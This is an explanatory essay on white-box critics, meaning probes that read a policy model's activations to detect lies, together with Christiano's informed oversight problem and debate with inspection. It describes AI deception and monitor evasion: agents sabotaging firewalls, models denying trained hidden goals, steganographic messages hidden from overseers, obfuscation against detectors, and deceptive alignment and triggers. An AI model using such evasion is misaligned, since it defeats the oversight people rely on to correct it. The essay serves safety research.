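# White-box critics: judging a policy by reading its internal activations

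## What a policy knows that its critic does not

White-box oversight means judging an AI system's output with the help of the numbers the system computed while producing it. It is more common to judge from text alone. A person, or more often a second language model, reads what the system wrote and did and decides whether something is wrong. Researchers disagree about how much the numbers improve these judgments.

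The *policy* is the system being judged, a term from reinforcement learning for whatever turns situations into actions. Nearly all the policies in this literature are large language models, some answering questions and some acting as agents that run commands on a computer. The *critic* judges the policy's output and may be a person, another model or a small classifier. A *black-box critic* sees only text: the policy's context, its output, and sometimes the reasoning it wrote before answering (its *chain of thought*). A *white-box critic* also sees the policy's *activations*.

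### Inside the policy

A language model cuts text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a long list of numbers. It then revises these lists in a series of steps called *layers*, of which a mid-sized model may have 64. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, set out the arithmetic for the transformer, the design behind most current language models. In each layer an attention module brings in information from other positions in the text, and a second module, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, transforms the list at each position separately. Neither module overwrites what was there. Each adds its result to the list, so that

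state after layer ℓ = state after layer ℓ−1 + attention output + MLP output.

This running total is the *residual stream*. At any layer, it equals the token's original numbers plus what every earlier module has added, which makes it a convenient place to look. All these intermediate numbers are called *activations*, as opposed to the *weights*, which are set during training and stay the same from one input to the next.

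After the last layer, the model turns the final state into probabilities for the next token and picks one, and only that token appears in the transcript. Running a 1,000-token transcript through 64 layers produces 64,000 lists of activations, each typically thousands of numbers long. White-box critics seldom read all of them. For example, *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) uses *probes*, which are small classifiers that learn to predict a property, such as lying, from activations. These probes read six layers, spread between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, and only over the last exchange of a conversation.

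### Equal ability, unequal knowledge

Even a critic exactly as capable as the policy, such as a second copy of the same model, is at a disadvantage. It has to infer the policy's reasons from the output, and quite different reasons could have produced the same output.

Hollinsworth and colleagues ran agents through 628 jobs from BashArena, a collection of tasks in which an agent administers computer systems. In some runs, they also told the agent to carry out a hidden, harmful side task. In 610 of the jobs, the agent could reach a database server only after adding it to the firewall's list of permitted addresses, so honest agents edited the list in most of their runs. Some of them also switched the firewall off while debugging and restored it later. Viewed one step at a time, these actions look just like sabotage. To tell honest work from sabotage, a critic has to compare each command with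 the job description, which has a median length of over 5,000 characters, and work out what the command was for. An agent carrying out the side task already knows this, because it chose the command to serve that task.

A policy's *private information* is whatever its computation contains about its output that the visible text does not show. Some evidence suggests that models can put a little of it into words. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) had 18 models answer questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explain each answer. Other models then tried to predict what the first model would answer about a slightly different patient, with and without the explanation. The explanations closed between 11% and 37% of the gap to perfect prediction. To test whether self-knowledge contributed, Mayne and colleagues substituted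 explanations by models from other families that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, even where the outside explainer was the stronger model. However, between 5% and 15% of self-explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer.

Other tests have given conflicting results. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B each learned to predict their own behavior and each other's from identical data. Each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself, so there was no sign of *privileged access*, meaning information about a model's internal state that the model can use but an outside observer cannot. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found that a model learned to describe itself faster than another model did. With 0.8% of the training data,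 Llama-3.1-8B reached 71% to 89% of its final scores at describing its own internal features, while Qwen3-8B reached 24% to 66% of its final scores at describing Llama's.

All of these experiments test whether a model can report or use its private information, which is a stricter test than whether it has that information. A null result shows that the model did not use the information, but someone reading the activations directly might still be able to.

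### Two kinds of falsehood

The private information that matters most for safety concerns deception, which needs a definition that applies to machines. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) count a model as lying when it makes a false statement while believing it false. They leave out the intent to deceive that ordinary usage also requires. Belief alone is hard to establish. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept any of three grounds for saying that a model believes something: the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as a tool result; the model says it when nobody is pressing it to say otherwise; or the model has done well on training data that it could not have mastered without taking the thing to be true.

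Their main distinction follows from these grounds. In a *contextual falsehood* the transcript itself shows that the model has reason to believe its statement false. An agent runs a test suite, the log records three failures, and the agent reports that everything passed. Any careful reader can catch that. An *introspective falsehood* is one that the model believes false although nothing in the transcript shows it, and a model's denial of a goal it acquired in training is the standard example. (False statements about well-known facts fall in between. They need no evidence in the transcript, but they also need no study of the particular model.)

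A model can act on a belief that it denies having. One of the models that Cooney and colleagues trained assumes that the user is a woman. When a user asks it to translate a sentence about being pleased with a trip into French, it writes the feminine *contente*. But when a user asks whether it takes them to be male or female, it replies that it has no information about their gender. A critic that sees only the second conversation has no reason to object to that reply.

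### Keeping score

Critics of this sort usually output a suspicion score. Suppose a critic scores four lies at 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five honest statements at 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and flags anything above 0.5. It catches three of the four lies, so its *recall* is 75%. It also flags one of the five honest statements, so its *false-positive rate* is 20%. Lowering the threshold can catch more lies, but it can also flag more honest statements.

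The *AUROC* does not require a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen lie scores above a randomly chosen honest statement, with ties counting half. The example has 4 × 5 = 20 such pairs, and the lie scores higher in 17 of them, so the AUROC is 0.85. Random scoring gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

A probe with a high AUROC can still miss most lies when its false-positive rate is kept low. One of Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes reached an AUROC of 0.90 on a model with a hidden habit of promoting itself, but caught only 17% of that model's lies at a false-positive rate of at most 2%. When dishonesty is rare, most alarms can also be false. If 10 steps in 10,000 are dishonest, a critic with 94% recall and a 1% false-positive rate will raise about 109 alarms, of which about 100 are false.

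The averaging method also matters. Denamganaï (2026) points out in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that computing AUROC within each conversation and then averaging effectively lets the critic use a different threshold for each conversation. If the lie scores 0.9 and the honest statement 0.7 in one conversation, and 0.5 and 0.3 in another, the critic ranks each pair perfectly. But any single threshold that catches both lies also flags the honest statement that scored 0.7, and the AUROC over the pooled scores is 0.75.

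### The same denial from two models

*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026), by the Deception Team at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, describes a policy that uses the word "incidentally" in every answer about physics and denies having any such goal unless the questioner supplies a password. The policy is a *model organism*, a model that researchers train to have a known hidden behavior so that they can test detection methods on it. When asked without the password whether they have a hidden goal about their choice of words, this policy and an ordinary model with no such goal both say no in the same words, but only the ordinary model is telling the truth.

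Suppose a critic scores many such exchanges, half from each model, by any method that uses only the transcript and, optionally, its own random coin flips. If the two models produce transcripts with the same probabilities, the critic's scores for lies and for honest denials have the same distribution. A randomly chosen lie is then as likely to score above a randomly chosen honest denial as below it, and since ties count half, the AUROC is 0.5. At any threshold, recall equals the false-positive rate. This holds however capable the critic is, so a panel of experts or a copy of the policy would get 0.5.

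The two models' transcript distributions will rarely match exactly, but a critic that reads only transcripts still can't separate the models well when the distributions are close. Let δ be the largest gap between the probabilities that the two models give to any set of transcripts. At every threshold, recall can exceed the false-positive rate by at most δ. Integrating over the false-positive rate then limits the AUROC to at most ½ + δ − δ²/2, which is 0.595 when δ = 0.1.

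The argument does not apply to activations, because the two models have different weights and so compute different activations on identical text. A probe that Hollinsworth and colleagues tried on a pair of this kind reached 0.995. Denamganaï gives the general rule that a critic with access to the transcript and something more can beat a transcript-only critic only on claims that the transcript does not settle.

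However, this premise is strong. A critic that can ask a physics question will discover the first model's secret fairly soon. The result applies when the critic has no question that would distinguish the two policies, for instance because the goal affects behavior only in circumstances the critic cannot reproduce. Some introspective falsehoods also fail to meet the premise. Hollinsworth and colleagues include false statements by Chinese models on politically sensitive questions, which a Claude model labeled by reading the text of the answers. A black-box critic fails on these only if it shares the policy's censorship, and Hollinsworth and colleagues assume that it does. "Introspective" describes what it takes to establish that the policy believes otherwise, but a critic with the right outside knowledge can sometimes identify a falsehood without establishing what the policy believes.

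### Having the information and being able to use it

One objection to the idea that activations hold hidden information is that the weights and the input completely determine them. Any randomness in the choice of tokens ends up in the text. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the internal representations of BERT, an early language model, cannot contain more information about a sentence's grammar than the sentence does, because processing data never adds information to it. For a given set of weights, the activations also determine the text. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in standard transformers different prompts almost surely lead to different internal states. The paper reports no collisions in billions of comparisons across six models and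 gives an algorithm that recovers the exact prompt from one layer's activations.

This is compatible with the example of the two denials. The critic there had the text but not the weights, and the same text is consistent with either model. If it also had the weights and the complete input (including any system prompt it had not seen), it could in principle run the policy and compute the activations itself, so receiving them would add no new information.

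"In principle" is carrying most of the load in that sentence. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, use the case of an opponent's encrypted messages. By the standard measure these contain full information about the opponent's plans, and they are useless to anyone who cannot decrypt them. Xu and colleagues' remedy is to fix a family of predictors that the observer is actually able to run, and then define

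usable information = (lowest expected loss without the data) − (lowest expected loss with the data),

where both minimums range over that family only. Under this definition computation can create information, as decryption does. A policy's layers may do something similar. If, on the way to a lie, the policy computes whether its statement is true, a simple classifier may be able to read the answer off the residual stream when no simple classifier could have got it from the raw text or from billions of weights. What the critic lacks, on this view, is a way of reading.

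By the same mathematics, a powerful enough critic could reconstruct the whole prompt from the activations and judge the text afresh, as a black-box critic would. A good score would then be little evidence that the critic had detected what the policy believed. Pimentel and colleagues argue that, in information-theoretic terms, a probe that finds structure in a representation is no different from one that has learned the task itself, and they recommend using the best-performing probe available. That advice works if the critic only has to give correct verdicts. Identical denials are a cleaner test of whether it can detect what the policy believes, because rereading the text doesn't help it tell them apart.

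### Four conditions

Reading activations helps a critic only if they contain the plan behind the output or the belief that the output contradicts. They might contain neither if, for example, a policy has learned to answer "No" to "Are you misaligned?" as a reflex, without any belief about the answer. Cooney and colleagues surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) considers the extreme case of a system that looks up its false answers in a cache, where presumably no internal pattern would let a classifier predict the next lie from earlier ones. FAR.AI's team expects more strategic deception to be different, because keeping a story consistent across many situations probably requires a working representation of the truth.

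A tool must also be able to extract the plan from the policy's activations. Linear probes, the simplest kind, find only what the policy represents as a direction in activation space. Any probe may also detect something that merely accompanied lying in the probe's training examples, rather than lying itself.

The critic must also be able to use the tool's output, whether a score or a one-sentence description, to reach better verdicts than it would from the text alone. Its false alarm rate must be low enough that someone is willing to investigate the alarms.

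Finally, the plan has to stay readable under training. Training a policy against a detector may produce *obfuscation*, a change in the policy's representations or outputs that hides the deception from the detector without removing it. Direct optimization can easily shift activations, which suggests that white-box critics would be easier to fool than black-box critics. FAR.AI's team thinks the opposite is true of ordinary reinforcement learning, where the pressure falls mostly on outputs and suppressing an existing representation tends to weaken some of the policy's abilities.

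## The argument for letting the critic read the policy's computation

In his 2016 essay *The informed oversight problem*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that a critic can be smarter than the policy it judges and still reward the wrong outputs, because being smarter does not tell it how the policy arrived at those outputs.

Christiano's setting is reinforcement learning, where training changes a policy so that it earns more reward. The policy A receives an input x and produces an output y = A(x). A critic B, which he calls an *overseer*, examines both and returns a number, B(x, y), which becomes A's reward. This number is only an estimate of the output's true value, U(x, y), which is what people care about.

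### Equal knowledge and honest effort

Suppose the policy and the overseer know the same things, and the overseer rewards each output with its honest expectation of U, the output's value. The policy can then predict its reward by estimating that value itself, because the overseer will reach the same estimate. Outputs therefore rank the same by expected reward as by expected value, so the policy gets the most reward by making its best effort, even if neither of them knows U exactly.

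Arbital's *Informed oversight*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, gives a weaker condition that would also be enough. The overseer's estimate of U has to be *efficient* relative to the policy, which roughly means that the policy can't predict the overseer's mistakes. For example, the overseer may misjudge the endings of novels, as long as the policy can't predict which endings the overseer will overrate.

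The policy's computation breaks this condition. While choosing y, the policy computes things that the overseer does not consider while judging y. A smarter overseer could perhaps have worked out any of them itself, but it doesn't know which ones the policy computed.

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) develops Christiano's example of plagiarism with a system that writes novels and is less intelligent than the human judging them. The system copies a published novel and rewrites it with a simple scheme so that a text search finds nothing. A human with both books side by side would see the plagiarism at once, but the judge doesn't know which book to compare it with.

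Suppose the policy can write an original story worth 0.7, or copy an obscure one that would be worth 0.9 if it were original but is worth 0 because it isn't. The overseer can't tell which stories are copied and gives each a 5% chance of being copied. It scores the copy at 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 and the original at 0.95 × 0.7 = 0.665, so the policy gets more reward for copying. If a more suspicious overseer raises the chance to 50%, the scores fall to 0.45 and 0.35, and copying still gets more reward.

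### The oracle

Christiano also gives a toy model for measuring how far behind the overseer is. Both A and B can query an oracle O, a black box that returns a fixed but random string for each input. An output counts as cheating if it has the form O(zxx), where zxx is some string z followed by two copies of the input x. To cheat, the policy picks a z, queries the oracle on zxx, and outputs the result.

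Let x be four bits long, say 1011. In this case z has 32 bits, and the policy's single query is z followed by 10111011. The overseer sees only x and y. To find out whether y is a cheat, it has to look for a z that produces it, and there are 2³² = 4,294,967,296 candidates. The oracle's replies have no pattern, so it can only try them one at a time. Even with a million times the policy's budget of queries, it would get through about 0.02% of them. (The replies must be much longer than 32 bits, or honest answers would often match one by accident.)

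If the overseer has a log of the policy's queries, it will see a single line, z10111011, and can confirm the cheat by repeating that query. If z had 64 bits, the log would still have one line, but without it an overseer making a million queries a second would need about 585,000 years to try every candidate.

The gap between the two overseers doesn't depend on intelligence, because O has no structure that a smarter overseer could exploit. Arbital replaces the oracle with a one-way function such as SHA-256, which is easy to compute and believed to be very hard to reverse. That version is closer to real computing, but the gap then depends on nobody finding a shortcut for reversing the function.

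The log is also unusually convenient, because the toy policy computes by calling an outside box and each call leaves a record. A policy that looks up artworks in an external memory would leave a similar record, and Christiano thought an overseer could simply check it. But if the policy memorized the artwork during training, the copying happens inside the network and leaves no list of queries to read. He thought exposing this kind of copying would take new techniques.

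### Repairs that leave the computation hidden

In some cases the overseer can get the information it needs by asking the policy. One of Arbital's examples is a policy that outputs part of a Sudoku solution, which is valuable only if the rest of the puzzle can be completed. The overseer may not be able to tell whether it can, but the policy has the full solution and benefits from showing it. A comment on the Arbital page distinguishes such cases from those in which there is a short proof that the output is bad but none that it is good. In the oracle game, a policy that cheated can prove it by revealing z, but an honest policy has no short proof that no such z exists.

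Hidden messages pose the same problem. Taylor and colleagues imagine a policy that draws pictures of cats and may be hiding messages to a third party in the lowest-order bits of the images, encrypted with that party's public key. Without the private key, the overseer has no effective way to tell the ciphertext from the random bits that would normally be there. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a 2017 talk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), suggests that even a policy less capable than a human might be able to hide messages from the overseer, since embedding a message may take polynomial time and detecting it exponential time.

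The overseer could give low marks to everything it doesn't understand. This is safe if it rejects enough, but a policy trained this way would never take actions that work well for reasons that are hard to discover, and those actions are much of the reason for having a capable policy. It is also unclear what the rule would forbid, because almost any action has some consequences that the overseer hasn't foreseen. Christiano later used the example of a policy that defends a computer system. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still miss an attack because it doesn't understand what the bits do.

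In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, William Saunders proposed catching cheats rarely and punishing them heavily. Saunders assumes that the overseer can describe a set of hints that always includes at least one that would expose the cheat. If the overseer has a 1-in-1,000 chance of drawing the right hint and the policy gains 1 unit by cheating, a penalty above 1,000 units makes cheating a loss on average. In the oracle game, a random guess at z is right once in 4.3 billion times, so the penalty has to exceed 4.3 billion. Saunders also assumes that the policy models the penalty correctly. A policy that learns only from rewards it has received could cheat a million times with about a 0.02% chance of ever being punished.

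*Informed oversight through an entropy-maximization objective* observes that many strategies may look good to the overseer, including some bad ones. It proposes also rewarding the policy for *entropy*, meaning for spreading its choices widely. This looks promising in the oracle game because honest strings vastly outnumber cheating ones. Christiano replied that the reward requires a second model that learns to estimate how likely the policy was to produce each output. That model lacks the same information as the overseer, so it can't distinguish O(zxx) with a random z from a truly random string any better than the overseer can.

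### Getting the policy's knowledge to the overseer

The other approach is to show the overseer the policy's thinking. Christiano considered several ways of doing this and found a difficulty with each.

One approach is to choose policies from a class of models that people can understand. A counterexample is a *cryptographically obfuscated* program, which has been rewritten to compute the same outputs while its code reveals as little as possible about how it does so. A class of models rich enough to contain all useful programs will also contain obfuscated versions of them. Therefore, no method is guaranteed to recover the information an arbitrary program uses by inspecting it, even with the whole program and a record of every step.

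This worst-case argument rules out a tool that works on every possible policy. It does not show that training produces obfuscated policies, and there is some reason to doubt that training would do so by default, since obfuscation makes a program larger and slower without improving its outputs. A guarantee therefore has to use some fact about where the policy came from, such as how it was trained. Success on every network tested so far does not guarantee that a tool will work on the next one.

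Another way is to train a second model, C, to explain A. C reads A's internal computation and gives the overseer any information relevant to the value of y. This is an early version of what researchers now call a reporter. In the oracle game, C would only have to find z in A's computation and pass it to the overseer.

Christiano's objection to C is that training fits A's internal representations to A's task, without making them easy for C to read. Training adjusts A's early layers to compute things the later layers can use, and adjusts the later layers to use them. C has to learn to interpret the resulting representations from the outside. It may therefore fail to find a fact that A uses all the time, even if it has as many parameters and as much training as A. Making C somewhat larger may not solve this, because C's disadvantage depends on how unfamiliar A's representations are to it, and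 nobody knows how to bound that.

Xu and colleagues' concept of usable information makes the claim more precise. A's activations may contain a lot of usable information for A's later layers and much less for the predictors C can learn. Llama-3.1-8B's early advantage over Qwen3-8B in learning to describe Llama's features is consistent with this, but it doesn't show that a different model can never do as well.

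One reason to expect the gap to be small in transformers is that A's later layers also have to read the residual stream, and each attention or MLP module begins by taking weighted sums of the numbers in it. Any fact that A uses must be in a form that these fairly simple operations can pick up, so it is unlikely to be as hard to recover as an encrypted message. C still has to learn which weighted sums matter and what they mean. And if A spreads the work over many layers, the relevant fact may never appear in full in any one place. The asymmetry is thus a good reason not to assume that C will succeed, but only experiments can show how much it hinders C.

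### Making the policy explain itself

If an outsider is at a disadvantage, A could instead produce the explanation itself, so that training shapes the same representations for acting and explaining. Taylor and colleagues describe Christiano's suggestion that A output a report r along with its action a. For a story, r might list the works it borrows from. They note that nobody knows what form reports should take in general. A list of sources would expose plagiarism, but it wouldn't reveal a hidden message or another problem that the designers hadn't anticipated.

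Even with a suitable format, the policy needs a reason to fill it in truthfully. The simplest training objective is

reward = B + λ · Info,

where B is the overseer's evaluation after reading the report, Info measures how much the report told it, and λ sets the weight on being informative. The story-writing policy from before has three options. Suppose that an original story offers little to reveal, so that Info is 0.1, and that a confession of plagiarism is very informative, at 0.9. To keep the sums simple, the overseer now takes a story to be original unless the report says otherwise.

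| What the policy does | B | Info | Reward if λ = 0.5 | Reward if λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes an original story | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Copies and says nothing | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.1 |
| Copies and confesses | 0 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

The policy copies and stays silent when λ is below 1.125, and above that it copies so that it can disclose the copying. It never does best by writing an original story, because silent copying always scores 0.2 higher. Saunders's *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* describes the same two failures in general terms. The policy picks actions that are easy to explain whether or not they are good, or it picks actions that look good and withholds the explanation.

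Christiano also considered training the two parts with separate gradients, where a *gradient* is the signal used to adjust each weight during training. The part that chooses the action would learn only from B, and the part that explains it would learn only from Info. The policy would then no longer be rewarded for plagiarizing so that it can give a good confession. But B still falls whenever the explanation exposes a fault, so the action part does better if it computes its cheat in a form that the explaining part can't read. Whether real training leads policies to do this is an empirical question. If the explaining part can't adjust the layers that the two share, it is also reading representations that training shaped for another purpose, as C was. If it can adjust them, the action depends on both objectives again.

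Saunders suggests a different fix. The overseer scores the action before reading the explanation, and rewards the explanation only for what it adds to what the overseer has already learned. The first time the policy confesses to plagiarism, it now earns 0.9 for the story plus a bonus for the new information, which is more than it would earn by staying silent at any positive λ. The next time the policy plagiarizes in the same way, the overseer recognizes it and gives a low score. Since each episode is separate, the policy gains nothing by delaying a confession.

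This depends on the overseer learning something general from each confession. Saunders says that the proposal doesn't help with deceptions that have no generalizable explanation, and the oracle game seems to be such a case. When the policy reveals one z, the overseer can recognize one bad string, but the policy can choose another z next time. Saunders also expects a dangerous period when a policy can carry out a deception but can't yet explain it well enough. One way he mentions for an overseer to generalize is to check a trace of the policy's computation for signs that accompanied the deception before. That would work in the oracle game, where every cheat leaves a query ending in xx, but the overseer would again need to read the policy's computation.

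### An overseer that knows what the policy knows

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) tries to define what an overseer would need to know to avoid all of these problems. It proposes a property called *ascription universality*. Informally, a universal overseer is at least as well informed as any computation it has to judge.

The definition requires a way to determine what a computation believes. The overseer can be asked a question in English, and its answer is taken as its belief. Asking would not work for the policy, which may answer dishonestly or not speak any language at all. Christiano instead allows every "reasonable" way of *ascribing* beliefs to it. For example, one could assume that a chess program is trying to win and infer from its move what it must believe about the position. Or, if a program outputs 1 for a certain number and would have output 0 had the number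 not been prime, one could conclude that it knows the number is prime. The overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any such method yields. "Reasonable" is defined only informally, but the main requirement is that the method must not do the hard work itself, as it would if it credited a program that always answers "yes" with a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

A second step compares the two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to ask that the overseer be more accurate about everything, since even learning a true fact can move some beliefs in the wrong direction. (Clouds are evidence of rain, including on the days when it stays dry.) Christiano's definition instead uses the viewpoint of an onlooker, such as the engineers who built the system. Write E for the onlooker's expectations, E_B for the overseer's and E_A for those ascribed to the policy. The overseer *dominates* the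 policy if

E[X | Φ(E_B, E_A)] = E[E_B[X] | Φ(E_B, E_A)]

for every bounded quantity X and every suitably simple piece of information Φ about the two sets of beliefs. In words, whatever the onlooker learns about what the overseer and the policy think, its best guess about X is whatever it expects the overseer to think.

Suppose the onlooker learns that the overseer puts the chance that a story was copied at 5%, while the policy's own computation puts it near 100%. An ordinary onlooker would side with the policy, because the policy was there when the story was written. Dominance requires the onlooker to stay at 5%. That is reasonable only if the onlooker trusts the overseer to have already taken into account everything the policy had to go on, and it has no basis for that trust if the overseer sees only the story.

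The overseer rewards each output with its expectation of U. If the policy chooses y₁ over y₂ because y₁ gets a higher reward, then the overseer expects y₁ to be more valuable. When the overseer dominates the policy, the onlooker expects the same, even after learning anything the policy knows about the two outputs. So from the onlooker's point of view, the policy has made the right choice. Under this condition, the original story beats the stolen one by 0.7 to 0, because the overseer knows whatever the policy knows about the theft.

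The proof is short because the premise contains most of the conclusion. It shows which property an overseer needs, but not how to build one that has it. The result is also relative to the onlooker. It implies that the engineers should not expect a trick to succeed, though one still could. In a discussion of the post, Christiano accepted that a policy will sometimes get lucky by acting on an assumption that the overseer finds silly but that happens to be true. The definition also requires the overseer to know everything the onlooker knows. Christiano regarded this as a flaw in the formalization and hoped a better definition would avoid it.

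### How much the overseer has to understand

Wei Dai, a computer scientist who questioned Christiano about these proposals, asked whether the overseer could avoid fully reverse-engineering a model and only make sure that the model wasn't doing anything malign. Christiano answered that the overseer needs to understand which facts the model knows. This is less than understanding everything the model does, and it doesn't require a definition of "malign".

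His example was linear regression, the standard method for fitting a straight-line relationship to data. Fitting the line by computer is much easier than choosing the coefficients by hand, but the finished model probably doesn't know anything that its user doesn't, so the overseer has nothing to extract from it, however many coefficients it has. Similarly, in the oracle game the overseer needs z but doesn't need to know how the policy formats its queries. This makes the job smaller, but beliefs have been ascribed to models only informally, without a precise line between a fact that a model knows and a calculation that it merely performs.

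Christiano's hard cases show how much work can remain. In one, training has found a program that answers questions about a room by simulating every atom in it. If there are two people in the room, the program arguably has beliefs about them, but those beliefs exist only as positions of atoms. The overseer has to find a *bridging hypothesis*, a translation from the program's low-level quantities to facts about people. In a stranger case, a program forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers under certain constraints, where one entry is the forecast and the others stand for related events. The overseer can easily learn from experience that the forecasts are good, but working out what the other entries mean, and whether to trust them, is much harder.

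In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano hopes that finding the translation will not be much harder than finding the program, because a program good enough to explain many high-level facts must already encode part of the correspondence. This hope is in tension with the 2016 asymmetry claim that training does nothing to make A's representations readable to anyone else. If he is right, an overseer with somewhat more resources than the policy could keep up as policies grow. Otherwise, the resources needed to read a policy may grow faster than those needed to train it, and overseers will eventually fall behind.

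For this reason Christiano splits universality into two problems. The first is whether an idealized procedure with perfect optimization would be universal without looking at the policy's internals. The second is whether a practical overseer could come close by using the policy's computation as a hint, for example by sharing weights and activations with the policy throughout training. He did not think any of his practical candidates was likely to be universal without further mechanisms.

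### Knowledge that the policy does not have

Even a universal overseer knows only what the policy knows, and a policy can fail in ways it doesn't know about beforehand. A policy might behave well until it sees that someone has factored RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that cryptographers published as a challenge, and then act against its users. Until that happens, the policy may have no belief about what it will do, so an overseer that shares all its beliefs gets no warning. Finding the trigger requires studying how the policy would act on inputs it hasn't seen.

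Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described a related gap. Suppose training searches for ways to deceive people and stores the results in the policy as something like a lookup table. Nobody would ascribe beliefs to a lookup table, so an overseer could be universal with respect to the finished policy and still miss the deception. Hubinger concluded that the overseer has to be universal with respect to the whole training process.

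Training can also exploit weaknesses in the overseer that the policy doesn't represent internally. If a line of thought about an unrelated topic happens to trigger an error in the overseer's scoring, it earns a high reward, so training reinforces it. The policy isn't planning an attack, so its activations contain no plan to find.

Besides supplying facts the overseer lacks, reading a policy's computation can reveal which attack the policy is planning. An overseer that sees only outputs has to guard against every attack, since the policy needs only one that works. Christiano's main hope for making an overseer secure was that it would be smarter than the policy and could also read its computation, so it could put all its effort into guarding against the attack the policy had chosen.

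## Debates in which each side can inspect the other

An overseer who can read a policy's computation may still be unable to follow it, especially if the policy is more capable than any person. *Debate* tries to make up for this by having AI systems help the overseer. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training a model to argue against a copy of itself. The two take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by pointing out the other's mistakes. The judge only has to follow the arguments, because the models come up with them.

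Debaters who exchange only text are black-box critics. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version of debate in which they can also inspect each other's internals.

### From cross-examination to inspection

Training begins with ordinary self-play. A model called Alice learns to win debates against a copy of itself, called Bob, in front of a human judge.

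Hubinger then adds cross-examination, which researchers at OpenAI developed in 2019 while running debates between people about physics puzzles. One puzzle is about what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing an air bubble melts. Suppose a dishonest debater says that the bubble makes the ice "lighter". This could mean that the ice weighs less or that it is less dense, and after an objection the debater can claim to have meant whichever is more convenient. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, describe this as a persistent problem. Their remedy is to question a copy of the debater from the moment just after it made the statement. The copy doesn't know how the debate continued, so it can't fit its answer to later objections. A dishonest debater must therefore settle every detail in advance or risk having its copies contradict each other in front of the judge.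 If it settles the details, the honest debater can go straight to the flaw.

People can only approximate this kind of cross-examination, but it is easy with a language model, which can be run again on the transcript up to any point. In theory, ideal debaters without cross-examination can convince an efficient judge of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. With cross-examination, they can do the same for any problem in NEXP, which includes problems whose solutions would take exponentially long to write down. Hubinger notes that no real model is an ideal debater, so the practical difference may be very small.

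The last step is to give both debaters transparency tools and let Alice win by showing the judge evidence of "problematic cognition" in Bob. With cross-examination, she can inspect Bob as he was at any earlier point, such as when he chose his answer. If Bob had copied an obscure novel, Alice could look for its title in his activations from when he wrote the text. Alice and Bob share the same weights, so she avoids much of the difficulty that Christiano expected an outside model to have in reading unfamiliar representations.

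### A debater who has to argue the wrong side

Alice chooses her position first, and Bob has to defend the second most probable answer, often without believing it. Under Cooney and colleagues' definition, he then spends much of the debate lying. If proof of lying were enough to win, Alice could ignore Bob's arguments and show the judge that he doesn't believe them. She would win even when she was sincerely mistaken and Bob was defending the right answer without believing it, and the judge would lose the scrutiny that debate is supposed to provide.

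Hubinger therefore looked for a condition that permits Bob's assigned lies but rules out *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well during training because it expects this to serve some other goal later. One candidate is *per-episode myopia*, which means that a debater cares only about winning the current debate. A debater would then violate the condition by planning for something outside the debate. Hubinger thought myopia might be difficult to enforce. Checking for it would also require more capable tools, because Alice would have to show why Bob lied. Hollinsworth and colleagues' probes are meant to detect statements that the model believes are false, so they would presumably flag Bob whether he lied to win the debate or to escape oversight.

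Another solution is to stop assigning sides. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a critic reads the proposer's answer and decides whether to agree. Neither model has to defend a position it doesn't believe, so lying can count as an offense again. However, the critic may have less reason to look hard for faults. A commenter on the three researchers' forum post summarizing the work, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), had worked on earlier debate experiments and objected that this was closer to an elaborate grader than to a debate, and that oversight research needs to test the adversarial case. The researchers agreed that their debates weren't adversarial. They plan to train with rewards that give nothing for agreement and penalize both models for agreeing on a wrong answer, but applying that penalty requires someone to know the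 right answer.

### Learning to catch deception

Hubinger also raises the problem of how the debaters would learn to inspect each other. They need to learn how to examine another model, that doing so can win debates, and which bad behavior to look for. Self-play may not help much at the start, because if neither copy tries an inspection, each still wins about half its debates and training has no successful inspection to reinforce. To practice catching deception, the debaters also seem to need deceptive opponents, which the training is supposed to avoid producing.

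Model organisms partly solve this. To create its policy with the secret word "incidentally", FAR.AI's team gave a model a prompt that described the goal and told the model to deny having that goal. They then trained a model to reproduce the resulting token probabilities without the prompt. Researchers can make such opponents in a controlled setting, keep them out of deployment, and record exactly what each one is hiding. A debater could practice against them and receive a reward for each correct accusation. It would also need to practice against ordinary models, or it would learn to accuse every opponent.

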